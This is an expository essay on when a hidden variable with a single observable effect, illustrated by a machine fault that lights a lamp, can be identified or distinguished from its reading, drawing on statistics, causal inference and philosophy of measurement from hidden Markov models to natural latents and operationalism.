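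For a two-state fault, full rank means that today's state changes the odds of a fault tomorrow. If every machine had a 10% chance of a fault each day regardless of the day before, readings of one machine on successive days would be no more informative than readings of separate machines. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) constructs counterexamples for larger models. Suppose there are two kinds of fault, and chance decides each day which kind a faulty machine has, always in the same proportions. The readings show only the average effect of the two kinds, so many pairs of separate effects fit them equally well. An on/off lamp has only two possible readings, so at most two distributions can be linearly independent, and the theorem can't cover a fault with three grades.

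A long record does let the inspector test part of the model. In this example, the covariance between today's lamp and the lamp k days later is

π(1 − π)(a − b)² × 0.8ᵏ,

where 0.8 is the difference between 82% and 2%. This gives about 0.052 after one day, 0.042 after two and 0.033 after three, falling by a fifth each time. If both faults and spells of damp lit the lamp, and the two lasted for different lengths of time, the covariances would generally not fall by a constant proportion. The inspector might then discover that the lamp has more than one persistent cause. But if damp alone lit the lamp, and came and went just as the fault does in the example, he would recover the same probabilities and might mistake the damp for the fault.

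A bias that never changes is harder still to find. If a gauge always reads two units too high, a pump with a wear of 10 gives the same readings as a pump with a wear of 12 and an accurate gauge, and years of watching won't separate them. Gassiat, Le Corff and Lehéricy discuss an earlier theorem about a hidden Markov signal with independent noise of unknown distribution. The theorem identifies both distributions only "up to translation", so we can add a constant to the signal and subtract it from the noise without changing the readings. Assuming that the noise averages zero would fix the constant, but a biased gauge violates that assumption.

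### Rebuilding a moving system from one signal

In a deterministic system, repeated readings of one signal can reveal variables that a single reading does not. A single photograph of a swinging pendulum shows its angle but not its speed. Two photographs taken a moment apart also reveal the speed, because the speed determines where the pendulum goes next.

The mathematician Floris Takens turned this idea into a theorem. Consider a system whose state moves on a smooth surface of d dimensions according to a fixed rule, and an instrument that gives one number, y(t), at each time. Collect m readings separated by a delay τ:

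[y(t), y(t − τ), …, y(t − (m − 1)τ)].

*Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a tutorial, gives the condition m ≥ 2d + 1, where m is the number of readings and d is the dimension of the state space. With a typical smooth instrument, that many readings are enough to give each state its own list of values. A pendulum's state consists of an angle and a speed, so d = 2 and five readings are enough. *A probabilistic Takens theorem* (2018) shows that about half as many are enough if we can ignore a set of states with probability zero.

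The pendulum's speed influences every later angle, so it is not a hidden variable with only one effect. Takens's theorem requires this kind of influence, because a part of the system that never affected the signal, even indirectly, would leave nothing in the signal from which to reconstruct it.

The guarantee also applies only to typical measurements. An instrument that recorded only the total energy of a frictionless pendulum would give the same number at every reading. *A probabilistic Takens theorem* therefore assumes that experimenters can slightly alter what they measure. The theorem also does not cover an on/off lamp, because its reading does not vary smoothly with the state.

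The inspector can check some of this from the signal. If the same recent readings lead to clearly different next readings, he has used too few delays or the signal is partly random. But real instruments are noisy, and *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) points out that Takens's original theorem does not cover how noise affects the reconstruction. Two states that are close together may produce lists of readings that are far apart, and the reverse can also happen.

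Even a perfect reconstruction has no natural units or names. *Kolmogorov-Sinai entropies identify optimal observables for prediction and dynamics reconstruction* (2026) describes it as correct up to an unknown *diffeomorphism*, which is a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. The reconstruction preserves the number of dimensions and the rate at which nearby states drift apart, but we can't tell from it which coordinate is the speed. We can't detect a constant bias either, because adding two units to every reading only moves the reconstructed shape.

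### Several parts in one signal

Take two pixels from a camera pointed at the machine, and suppose that each shows some part of a hidden signal plus noise:

Y₁ = S₁ + ε₁ and Y₂ = S₂ + ε₂.

Nobody knows the distribution of the noise. In their deconvolution paper, Gassiat and colleagues show that we can still recover the distributions of the signal and the noise, up to a translation. The two noises must be independent of each other and of the signal, while the two parts of the signal must depend on each other in a suitable way. A little algebra shows why this helps. Because the noises are independent, their characteristic functions cancel:

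φ_Y(t₁, t₂) / [φ_Y(t₁, 0) φ_Y(0, t₂)] = φ_S(t₁, t₂) / [φ_S(t₁, 0) φ_S(0, t₂)].

The left-hand side contains only observable quantities, and the right-hand side contains only the signal. This holds wherever the denominators are not zero.

The theorem also requires the signal to have lighter tails than a normal distribution. Any quantity with fixed limits meets this condition, such as wear that can't go below zero or beyond complete destruction. A normally distributed signal doesn't meet it, so the theorem doesn't contradict the previous section, where two gauges failed. If the wear has light enough tails, two readings of the same wear with independent errors are enough to recover its distribution up to an unknown shift.

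Readings from two pixels can't establish whether their noise is independent. If a smudge on the lens darkens both, the method will treat the smudge as part of the signal.

If each pixel depends on several hidden sources through an unknown curved function, independent snapshots are not enough to recover the sources. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that this is true even if the sources are independent and non-normal. Those two properties are enough when the mixture is linear and has no noise, but a curved mixture also requires structure over time or another recorded variable that changes how the sources behave.

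Separating a bias from the quantity of interest usually requires a reading that the bias doesn't affect. In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) consider reports of disaster losses in US counties, which depend on the actual damage and on how well each county collects data. They first learn about the damage from other measurements, such as sensor readings, which they assume are unaffected by reporting practices. They then look for the bias in the part of the reports that the damage doesn't explain. The separation depends mostly on the assumption that these other measurements provide a second channel free of the bias. Even so, the score their method gives the bias can be reversed or rescaled without changing the predicted data, so a high score may mean that the bias is present or that it is absent.

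### When a cause of the fault is on record

The inspector may also have a record of something that causes the fault, like the running hours in the previous section. Suppose the pumps use three kinds of oil, and the oil can affect the gauge only by causing the fault. If the fault is either present or absent, the readings for each oil must again be a blend of the same two distributions.

Here is a table that cannot arise in this way. Each entry is the share of all pumps with that oil and that reading.

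| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil A | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Oil B | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Oil C | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

If a two-valued fault were the only link between the oil and the gauge, each oil's distribution of readings would be a blend of the same two distributions. The three oils' distributions, plotted as points, would then lie on a straight line, but they form a triangle. The table's determinant would also be zero, but it is 1/108. So either the fault has at least three values, or the oil affects the gauge by some other route.

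Zjawin, Wolfe and Spekkens (2021), in *Restricted Hidden Cardinality Constraints in Causal Models*, use this table to detect a direct effect between two variables that share a two-valued hidden cause. Their general test uses the *nonnegative rank* of the table, which is the smallest number of terms we need to write it as

P(x, y) = Σ_z P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z).

If Z is the only link between X and Y, Z must have at least that many values. The test applies whether Z lies between X and Y or is a common cause of both.

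A simpler test uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *Entropic Inequality Constraints from e-separation Relations in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2021) applies it to a hidden gene that affects two traits. A gene with three variants can create at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of mutual information between the traits. The paper's example table has about 1.594 bits, so such a gene can't fully explain it. The oil table would pass this test, because a two-valued fault could create up to 1 bit and the table contains only about 0.58.

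Passing the rank test can be evidence of a hidden fault, but it isn't proof. *Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference* (2018) shows that if tables are generated at random with a direct link, there is zero probability that a hidden variable with too few values could account for one exactly. An unexpectedly low rank therefore needs an explanation, but Janzing, Sgouritsa and colleagues (2012) point out in *Detecting low-complexity unobserved causes* that a simple threshold can also produce it. If thick oils all give one distribution of readings and thin oils all give another, the table has only two distinct rows, even with no fault involved.

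Janzing and colleagues also show how to recover a two-valued hidden variable, though not which value is which. For readings with finitely many values, they assume that each hidden state can produce some reading that the other never produces. Suppose pumps on oil A read low, middle and high with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and pumps on oil B with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If we extend the line through these two distributions as far as it can go without making a probability negative, its endpoints are the distributions for the two hidden states, (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0.8). If the first is for sound pumps and the second for faulty pumps, 25% of pumps on oil A and 75% of pumps on oil B are faulty.

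But the same data would arise if the distributions were (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for sound pumps and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for faulty ones, with fault rates of about 17% and 83%. We can't check the extra assumption from the table. The oil record also provides information about the fault that the lamp inspector didn't have, and with an on/off lamp there would be nothing to test.

### When the hidden distribution can have any shape

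The previous section's result for three lamps assumed that we know how many values the fault can take. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, consider what happens without that assumption. They take p yes/no readings of a continuous hidden variable. In one dimension, their model is

P(X_j = 1 | Z = z) = f(β_j + α_j z),

where f is a known S-shaped curve, β_j sets how often reading j is positive, and α_j sets how strongly it responds to Z. The readings are conditionally independent. The distribution of Z can have almost any smooth shape, although its mean is fixed at 0 and its variance at 1 to settle the units.

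They prove that exact identifiability fails for almost every set of parameters, however many readings there are. If we change the parameters slightly, we can change the distribution of Z so that every observable pattern keeps exactly the same probability. This is possible because p readings have only 2^p possible patterns, while a smooth curve can be changed in infinitely many ways. One of their examples starts with a standard normal distribution, changes one β_j, and compensates by reshaping the curve only between −1 and 1. Fixing finitely many more of the distribution's moments, such as its skewness, doesn't help.

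Even the number of hidden variables can be ambiguous. Cui and Xu show that adding another hidden variable with weak effects can produce exactly the same observations as changing the distribution of the existing ones.

The same paper shows that this ambiguity becomes very small when there are many readings. Under further conditions, the largest difference between parameters that fit equally well is at most

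C exp[−c(log p)²],

where C and c are positive constants. This falls faster than any fixed power of 1/p. The shape of the hidden distribution is harder to pin down, with an ambiguity that falls only like 1/√p. The conditions include limits on the tails of Z and on the size of the parameters, and taken together the readings must keep responding to every hidden variable as their number grows. A psychologist with hundreds of suitable questions may therefore have little to worry about. The guarantee begins only once p is large enough, so it does not help someone with one lamp.

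### What the recovered variable is called

Suppose one of these methods works and the inspector recovers a hidden variable with two states. He knows how common each state is, how long it lasts and how often the lamp comes on during it. He still doesn't know whether either state is the fault. McCormick distinguishes how good a proxy is from what it is a proxy for, and the statistics mostly address how good it is.

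McCormick proves that we can replace a hidden variable with any reversible function of it if we change the description of the instrument to match. If wear becomes the logarithm of wear and the gauge's response changes accordingly, the predicted readings stay the same. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, describe how assumptions reduce this freedom. In their framework, where the noise is fixed, a transformation of the hidden variable remains possible only if it fits both the instrument's assumed form and the variable's assumed distribution. If we assume that a gauge responds linearly to wear and that wear has a standard normal distribution, the only change left is to reverse the scale, as with the three gauges in the previous section. If wear may have any mean and variance, we can also shift and stretch the scale.

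None of this establishes that the scale measures wear. Janzing and colleagues give the extreme case of a thermometer that always shows the exact temperature. If the temperature and the reading never differ, no statistical method can determine which of them another variable depends on.

The inspector needs something that connects one of his two states to the inside of the machine before he can call it "the fault". He could ask a mechanic to open some machines whose lamps are usually lit and some whose lamps are usually dark. If the machines with lit lamps had damp wiring and no other problem, his estimates might be accurate, but they would be estimates of how often the wiring gets damp.

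## What a hidden variable adds when it has only one effect

Suppose the mechanic never opens the machines, so a lit lamp remains the only sign of a fault. The inspector could then describe the factory without mentioning faults, by reporting that 13.5% of the lamps are lit. If he does mention faults, he may only be renaming the lamps' behavior, or he may be making a further claim that could turn out to be false. Psychologists of the 1940s faced the same choice when they explained rats' behavior with terms like "drive" and "habit strength", which stood for nothing anyone had observed.

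### A name for the data or a claim about the machine

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) proposed separate terms for the two uses. An *intervening variable* is a quantity that we calculate from observed quantities, without claiming that anything unobserved exists. A *hypothetical construct* is an unobserved thing, event or process that we suppose exists. Their examples from physics are the resistance of a wire and the electron, respectively. When we state a wire's resistance, we state only how much current will flow at a given voltage. The evidence for electrons also consists of observations, but when we say that electrons exist, we claim more than that those observations occur.

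MacCorquodale and Meehl say intervening variables have three features that hypothetical constructs lack. We can define every word in an intervening variable's description by observations, we can get its value by grouping terms in an equation that fits the data, and statements about it are true if and only if the equation holds. The particles in the kinetic theory of gases are a hypothetical construct. The theory says that a gas consists of small particles that hit the walls of its container, which implies the law that pressure multiplied by volume is constant at a fixed temperature. The law does not imply that there are particles. If there were none, the theory would be false but the law would still hold. Following the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, MacCorquodale and Meehl call what the theory claims beyond the law its *surplus meaning*.

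Their main example of an intervening variable comes from the psychologist Clark Hull, who fitted an equation for how strongly an animal has learned a response:

habit strength = M(1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN)).

Here w is the size of the reward, t is the delay before it, t′ is the time between the signal and the response, and N is the number of rewarded trials. The other letters are constants. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that we could name the last bracket "cumulative reinforcement", although it depends on only one observed quantity, N. If i were 0.1, cumulative reinforcement would be 0.63 after ten trials and 0.86 after twenty. Asking whether it exists is just asking whether learning follows this curve. MacCorquodale and Meehl also count 15 ways of grouping the equation's four factors into named quantities, all of which make the same predictions.

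The inspector could likewise define a machine's "fault level" as the proportion of checks on which its lamp is lit, much like the "true score" of classical test theory. Nothing a mechanic found inside the machine could then prove him wrong. But if by "fault" he means a cracked bearing, a mechanic could prove him wrong by finding the bearing sound, even if the lamp had behaved exactly as he expected. MacCorquodale and Meehl similarly remark that the behaviorist B. F. Skinner claimed nothing about events inside the animal, so discoveries about those events could not prove him wrong.

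They also warn against switching between the two uses. A psychoanalyst may introduce "libido" as a general term for sexual needs, then explain a patient's symptoms by saying that the libido has been dammed up and flowed back into earlier channels. The inspector would make the same mistake if he defined "fault" as "whatever lights the lamp" and then ordered new bearings on the assumption that the fault was in the bearings.

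### Where the surplus meaning could come from

If the lamp is the only sign of the fault, the surplus meaning has to come from something other than the readings, such as knowledge of how the machine works. An engineer may know that the machine has bearings, that bearings crack, and that the lamp's sensor responds to vibration. This knowledge gives "fault" more meaning than "whatever lights the lamp" and makes some candidate faults more plausible than others. MacCorquodale and Meehl similarly require a hypothetical construct to be compatible with what neighboring sciences have found. They reject the hydraulic version of libido because the nervous system has no pipes for it to flow through. But engineers learned about bearings by taking machines apart, so the inspector would still be relying on a second channel, one that other people observed.

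Believing in a hidden fault can also lead us to expect other effects. Someone who believes that a bearing is cracked can predict metal dust in the oil, or a visible crack once the casing is off. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discuss psychological tests for which no outside standard fully defines the quality being tested. One example is the MMPI, a personality questionnaire whose makers originally chose questions that separated groups of patients from other people. Researchers later described the personality that goes with each pattern of scores, and clinicians could use these descriptions to predict things that nobody had yet used to check the test.

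These predictions concern other effects of the fault. The more we say about what the fault is, the more effects we normally expect it to have. We would not expect a crack to light a lamp yet be impossible for any mechanic to see, hear or feel. So when people say that a hidden variable has only one effect, they are usually describing what they can observe of it.

We can still imagine a fault that has no effect other than lighting the lamp. Saying that such a fault exists means that something in the machine, distinct from the lamp and its wiring, lights the lamp and would stop doing so if removed. MacCorquodale and Meehl would treat this as an ordinary claim about what exists. They compare the existence of hypothetical constructs to that of Singapore, and they think scientists with theoretical interests should want claims about these constructs to be true as well as convenient. Operationalists,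 who identify a concept with the procedure for measuring it, would say that the claim adds nothing. Whoever is right, the lamp's readings are not evidence for the claim, because a noisier lamp with no fault would give the same readings.

A second effect would change this, even for someone who avoids claims about unobserved things. MacCorquodale and Meehl's example is electric current, which we can measure by the silver it deposits, the needle it deflects or the hydrogen it separates from water. We could define "amount of current" by any one of these, but only observation can show that the silver and needle measurements agree. If we had only the needle, and defined current by its deflection, no observation could conflict with the definition.

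### Counting the links

In 1959, the psychologist Neal Miller used thirst to show how a variable between causes and effects can reduce the number of links needed to connect them. An experimenter can make a rat drink by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution, and can then measure how much water the rat drinks, how fast it presses a bar to get water, or how much bitter quinine it takes to stop it drinking. Connecting each cause directly to each effect takes nine links, but we need only six if all three causes produce thirst and thirst produces all three effects.

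In general, n causes and m effects need n × m direct links, or n + m links through a middle variable. The number saved is

nm − (n + m) = (n − 1)(m − 1) − 1.

| Causes | Effects | Direct links | Links through a middle variable | Links saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A hidden variable with only one effect always adds one link, however many causes it has. Suppose running hours, poor oil and overloading all wear out a bearing, and the only sign of wear is a lamp. Connecting the three causes directly to the lamp takes three links. Including wear takes four, because each cause is linked to wear and wear is linked to the lamp.

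Links are only a rough measure of complexity, so we also count the adjustable numbers. Suppose each cause changes each measure by a fixed amount. Without thirst, three causes and three measures need nine numbers, one for each pair. With thirst, the effect of cause i on measure j is αᵢβⱼ, where αᵢ is how much thirst the cause produces and βⱼ is how strongly the measure responds to thirst. That makes six numbers, but choosing the unit of thirst fixes one of them, which leaves five.

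A model with five numbers can't fit every possible set of nine effects. If salt makes a rat drink twice as much extra water as dry food does, it must also have twice the effect of dry food on bar pressing and on tolerance of quinine. A different result would be evidence against a single thirst of this kind. MacCorquodale and Meehl raise a similar possibility for Hull, who treated the speed of a response, its probability and its resistance to extinction as functions of one hidden "reaction potential". These three measures should then be perfectly correlated, apart from measurement error, though not necessarily linearly. MacCorquodale and Meehl leave it to experiments to decide whether they are.

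With only one effect, the model needs n numbers with or without the middle variable, so including it no longer reduces the count. Any n numbers can be written as αᵢβ₁, so including the wear doesn't restrict how the causes can affect the lamp, which leaves nothing to test. The rank test in the previous section could detect a hidden fault behind a single gauge only because it limited the number of values the fault could take.

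### Sober's test

Skinner argued in the 1950s that psychologists could leave out inner states even if those states exist. If hours without water cause thirst, and thirst causes drinking, we can predict and control the drinking from the hours alone. Learning about the thirst may explain how drinking depends on the hours, but it can't change that dependence. He was right about single chains like this one. The chain from running hours to fault to lamp is another example, since, as we saw, a direct arrow from hours to lamp fits the same records.

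His argument fails if the inner state has two effects. In *Black box inference*, Sober (1998) suggested an empirical procedure for testing models with intervening variables against models without them. He applied it to a conditioning experiment and to the question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. In *Snipping or Editing?*, Andrews (2016) describes a version from Sober's later book *Ockham's Razors*, which compares an individual's performance on two tasks.

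The book's version relies on *screening off*. If two effects share only the situation that produces them, then among cases where the situation is the same, knowing about one effect doesn't help us predict the other. The situation screens the effects off from each other. If a hidden state influences both effects, they may still be correlated when the situation is the same.

To apply this to the machines, we need a second effect, so let the fault also cause a rattle. Consider only the machines that have run for exactly 1,000 hours, and suppose that 10% of them are faulty. The lamp is lit on 90% of the faulty machines and 5% of the sound ones, and the rattle occurs in 80% of the faulty machines and 10% of the sound ones. Overall, 13.5% of the machines have a lit lamp and 17% rattle. If running hours caused each effect separately, both would occur in

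0.135 × 0.17 = 2.3%

of the machines. With the fault behind both of them, the figure is

(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.05 × 0.10) = 7.65%.

The inspector can tell these apart by counting, but only if he recorded the lamp and the rattle on the same machines. Surveying lamps in one factory and rattles in another would give him only the separate rates, 13.5% and 17%. He also needs to know each machine's running hours, since lamps and rattles might occur together only because older machines have more of both.

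The test can miss a real fault. If every machine developed the fault at exactly 900 hours, all the machines in the 1,000-hour group would be faulty, and their lamps and rattles would be independent of each other. The test can detect the fault only if some machines in the same situation have it and others don't.

The test can also detect something other than the fault. A loose casing might rattle and let damp into the wiring, which would light the lamp, so the two effects would occur together even in machines without the fault. Andrews makes a related objection about the chimpanzees, arguing that each of the rival accounts of their behavior can include a variable that unifies the two tasks, so both can predict a correlation. A positive result is therefore evidence that the two effects share some hidden cause, but the researcher needs other evidence to identify that cause.

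An inspector who looks once at one lamp has no second effect to compare with the first. Two looks at the same lamp could provide the two effects if the fault lasts from one look to the next, but the inspector could again mistake lasting damp for the fault.

### Parsimony and truth

One objection is that Miller's count has little to do with whether a hidden variable exists. The fault in a sealed machine adds a link to the diagram, but a mechanic who removes the casing may still find the fault. A middle variable can also greatly reduce the number of links without corresponding to any one thing. A university might use a single "student quality" score to connect a dozen causes with a dozen outcomes, even if the score combined several unrelated abilities. MacCorquodale and Meehl accept that intervening variables need not correspond to any one thing, and say that the only rule for choosing among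 them is convenience.

One reply is that simpler models often predict better. A model with many adjustable numbers can fit accidents in the data that won't recur. *Akaike's criterion*, which statisticians use to compare models by how well they should predict new data, therefore includes a penalty for each number:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, L is the highest probability that the model can give to the data, and a lower score is better. If thirst lets us replace nine parameters with five and the model fits nearly as well, the criterion favors thirst. As Andrews notes for the chimpanzees, the advantage depends on the rival model really needing more parameters.

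The same criterion counts against including a fault that has only one lamp. A model with only the lamp needs one parameter, the share of lamps that are lit. A model with a fault has three and fits no better, so its score is worse by 4. This is only a rough guide, because Akaike's derivation assumes that the parameters are identifiable, and here they aren't. The difference in score is a reason to use the simpler model to predict how many lamps will be lit, but not to think that the machines are sound, because the simpler model would still score better if a tenth of them were faulty.

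Sober's test is better evidence because the two models it compares make different predictions. Where they make the same predictions, the inspector can use what Andrews calls "the razor of silence", leaving the fault out of his account because he doesn't need it, without claiming that there is no fault.

### When two agents must share a hidden variable

A hidden variable that any person or system would need in order to explain the data seems to be more than one person's way of summarizing them. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose predictions agree but whose hidden variables may differ, and work out when the two would arrive at the same variable. They assume that there are at least two observables, X₁ and X₂, and that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the data into them.

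They define two conditions. A hidden variable satisfies *mediation* if it meets the "local independence" definition of a latent variable, so that the observables are independent once we know its value. It satisfies *redundancy* if each observable is enough on its own to determine it:

Z = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A *natural latent* is a variable that satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from either of two well-separated portions of the gas. Once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing more about one portion from the detailed state of the other.

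Suppose that Alice's hidden variable, Z_A, and Bob's, Z_B, both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. She could then translate from his model into hers, because the value of his variable would determine the value of hers.

If the conditions hold exactly and Z_A is a natural latent, then Z_A is a function of Z_B. To see why, fix any value of Z_B. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Z_A, so they are always equal to each other. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Z_A has just one value for each value of Z_B.

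For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable. X₁ can't vary with X₂ once X₁ is fixed, so this choice satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable must be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so Alice's variable must also be a function of X₂, and being a function of each is the redundancy condition. It also follows that if both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, and the two differ only in how they label the values.

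If every machine has two perfect lamps that are conditionally independent, the fault is a natural latent. Ordinary lamps meet the redundancy condition only roughly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits of entropy, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If mediation holds to within ε₁ and redundancy to within ε₂, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

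In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats the process. The second batch of flips leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Knowing the coin's bias must therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

The bound is much less useful for two ordinary lamps. When 10% of machines are faulty, the uncertainty about whether a given machine is faulty is 0.47 bits. Looking at one lamp reduces this to 0.20 bits on average, and the bound is twice that, or about 0.41 bits. Alice is therefore guaranteed that Bob's variable leaves at most 0.41 bits of uncertainty about the fault, which is only slightly less than the 0.47 bits for somebody who knows nothing about the machine.

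The bound tightens quickly with more looks. Suppose the inspector looks at one lamp ten times while the fault stays the same and the lamp's errors are independent between looks. He can treat the first five looks as X₁ and the last five as X₂. Five looks leave about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the fault, so the bound falls to about 0.02. Any hidden variable that explains how the two sets of looks are related must then almost determine the fault.

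That conclusion depends on the fault being the only lasting influence on the lamp. If damp in the wiring also lasted for all ten looks, the fault alone would not satisfy mediation. The best candidate for a natural latent would then be how often this lamp tends to light, which is close to its "true score".

### Natural latents with one observable

The theorem doesn't cover a lamp that the inspector sees only once, but we can still apply the definitions. With one observable, the local independence equation is trivially true, so every variable satisfies mediation. Redundancy requires only that Z = f(X), so any function of the reading counts as a natural latent. For a gauge that shows whole numbers, the natural latents include the reading itself, the reading rounded to the nearest ten, and whether the reading is odd.

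An on/off lamp has only two such functions, apart from changes of label: the state of the lamp and a constant. The fault is one of these functions only if the lamp is perfect, so that the fault and the lamp always match.

Earlier accounts of natural latents used a different redundancy condition, under which we must still be able to recover the hidden variable after dropping any one observable. With three or more observables, this is easier to satisfy than the condition in the 2025 paper. For example, a single roll of a die doesn't reveal its bias, but 999 rolls out of 1,000 reveal it almost as well as all of them. With two observables the conditions are the same, since dropping one leaves the other.

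With one observable, this second condition becomes the stricter of the two. If we drop the lamp, no observables remain, so we can recover only a constant. In a probabilistic version of the condition, the dropped observable must add no information about the hidden variable beyond what the others provide. With one lamp, this also allows variables unrelated to the lamp, such as the toss of a coin in another city. None of the versions selects a fault that lights the lamp imperfectly.

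The guarantee of translation also fails, because with only one observable, a constant satisfies mediation. Bob can therefore use a constant, which amounts to having no hidden variable. Alice's variable can be a function of that constant only if it is constant too. If Alice believes in a fault and Bob believes in a noisy lamp, they can agree on every prediction about the lamp even though nothing in his model translates as "fault".

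Recording the same lamp reading twice doesn't help the inspector tell the fault from the reading. Suppose he and a colleague look at the lamp together and each writes down what it shows. The two records have a natural latent, but it is the state of the lamp. Either record determines that state, and given the state, the records hold no further information about each other. If the lamp ever errs, the fault fails the mediation condition, because the two records always agree, even when the lamp is wrong. To favor the fault over the reading, the inspector needs records with separate errors.

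### Variables that people care about anyway

Many of the things people most want to know are not natural latents of anything they usually observe, so we would leave out a great deal if we counted only natural latents as real or as worth representing. A doctor may care whether a patient has an early cancer that no routine test reliably detects, and the inspector cares about the 10,000 faulty machines whose lamps are dark. Other variables show up only in combinations of observations. If a safe opens only when two dials show the same digit, someone who sees just one dial can't tell whether it will open. Similarly, no one could tell from a single atom of a dog that it belongs to a dog.

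Choosing larger observables can help with some of these. Wentworth and Lorell do this with the die by comparing the first 500 rolls with the second 500 instead of treating each roll as a separate observable. A large enough piece of a dog will also show what animal it came from. But this works only if there are many observations to group, so it doesn't help with a single glance at a lamp.

The theorem is also only about guarantees. If Alice's variable is not a natural latent, some Bob could make all the same predictions with a hidden variable that doesn't determine hers, but the actual Bob's variable may still determine it. For example, two mechanics may mean exactly the same thing by "fault" because the same teacher opened the machines and showed them, even though neither could have worked it out from the lamps.

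## Whether an internal state with one source of information stands for the cause or the reading

The two mechanics mean the same thing by "fault" because a teacher opened the machines for them. The lamp controller had no such help, since its makers trained it using only the lamp. It contains a state that comes on whenever the lamp does. Some philosophers would say there is nothing to find out about what this state stands for, because a fault that people can detect in only one way is no different from the reading. Others think the fault and the reading differ, but that nothing about so simple a system settles which one the state stands for. A third group thinks the answer depends on the controller's history.

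### When a concept is a way of measuring

The physicist Percy Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ones before he could say what pressure he had reached. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view known as *operationalism*.

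Bridgman's best argument came from Einstein. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time. Einstein realized they needed a procedure for judging this, and proposed checking whether light from the two events arrives together at the midpoint between them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains, Bridgman thought physics would not have needed Einstein's revolution if physicists had always asked how they would measure the things they talked about.

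Bridgman applied the same test to length. We can measure a football pitch with a ruler, but we measure the distance to the moon by timing light. He concluded that length measured by ruler and length measured by light are strictly two concepts. If the two procedures agree wherever we can use both, we have only a "practical justification for retaining the same name".

If looking at the lamp is the only way to detect a fault, then for Bridgman "fault" means "lit lamp", and "the fault" and "the lit lamp" are two names for the one thing the controller's state could stand for. Opening the machine is a different operation, so for him it defines a different concept, and the controller doesn't use it. Adding a microphone to the controller would not turn its state into an abstraction either. A fault detected by its rattle and a fault detected by the lamp would be two concepts even if the two methods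 always agreed, so no state could stand for one fault with several effects.

This view makes it hard to explain how the lamp could be wrong. If a fault is just a lit lamp, a dead bulb can't hide one. An operationalist could define the operation more fully as testing the bulb and then looking at the lamp, and Bridgman did want scientists to specify every detail. But the obvious reason to test the bulb is that a dead one might fail to show a fault, and that is possible only if the fault is something other than the light.

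Einstein himself did not accept Bridgman's standard. He replied that a physical theory doesn't need an operational test for each of its statements. Most philosophers now reject operationalism as a theory of meaning. The inspector can mean a cracked bearing by "fault" even if he can't check for one.

### How physicists tested thermometers

Someone who believes that temperature is more than a thermometer reading has to say which thermometers are right. In the eighteenth century, thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings, even though their makers had set them all to read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26.

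The philosopher Hasok Chang calls the difficulty the *problem of nomic measurement*, where "nomic" means "involving a law". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, sets out the steps. We want to know a hidden quantity Z, so we infer it from a reading X, using a law

Z = f(X).

To test the law, we would have to compare values of Z with values of X. But the only values of Z we have are those we worked out from X using the law.

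In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to solve this problem by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50 degrees, and other proportions should give other known temperatures. In a mixture that he calculated to be at 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so he favored mercury. His calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton later argued that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were cooler. They would have needed a thermometer that they already trusted to settle the disagreement.

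In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He required thermometers of the same type to agree with each other, which he called "comparability". Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal read 360.5, and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees, even above 300 degrees.

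For this test, Regnault relied on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real property has at most one value in a given situation. If two thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one must be wrong, so Regnault did not need to know the true temperature.

Two measurements that agree may still both be wrong. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that Regnault showed air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, but not that they were correct. He was also lucky to get a clear result. His test would have been inconclusive if two types of thermometer had each been consistent but disagreed with each other, or if no type had been consistent.

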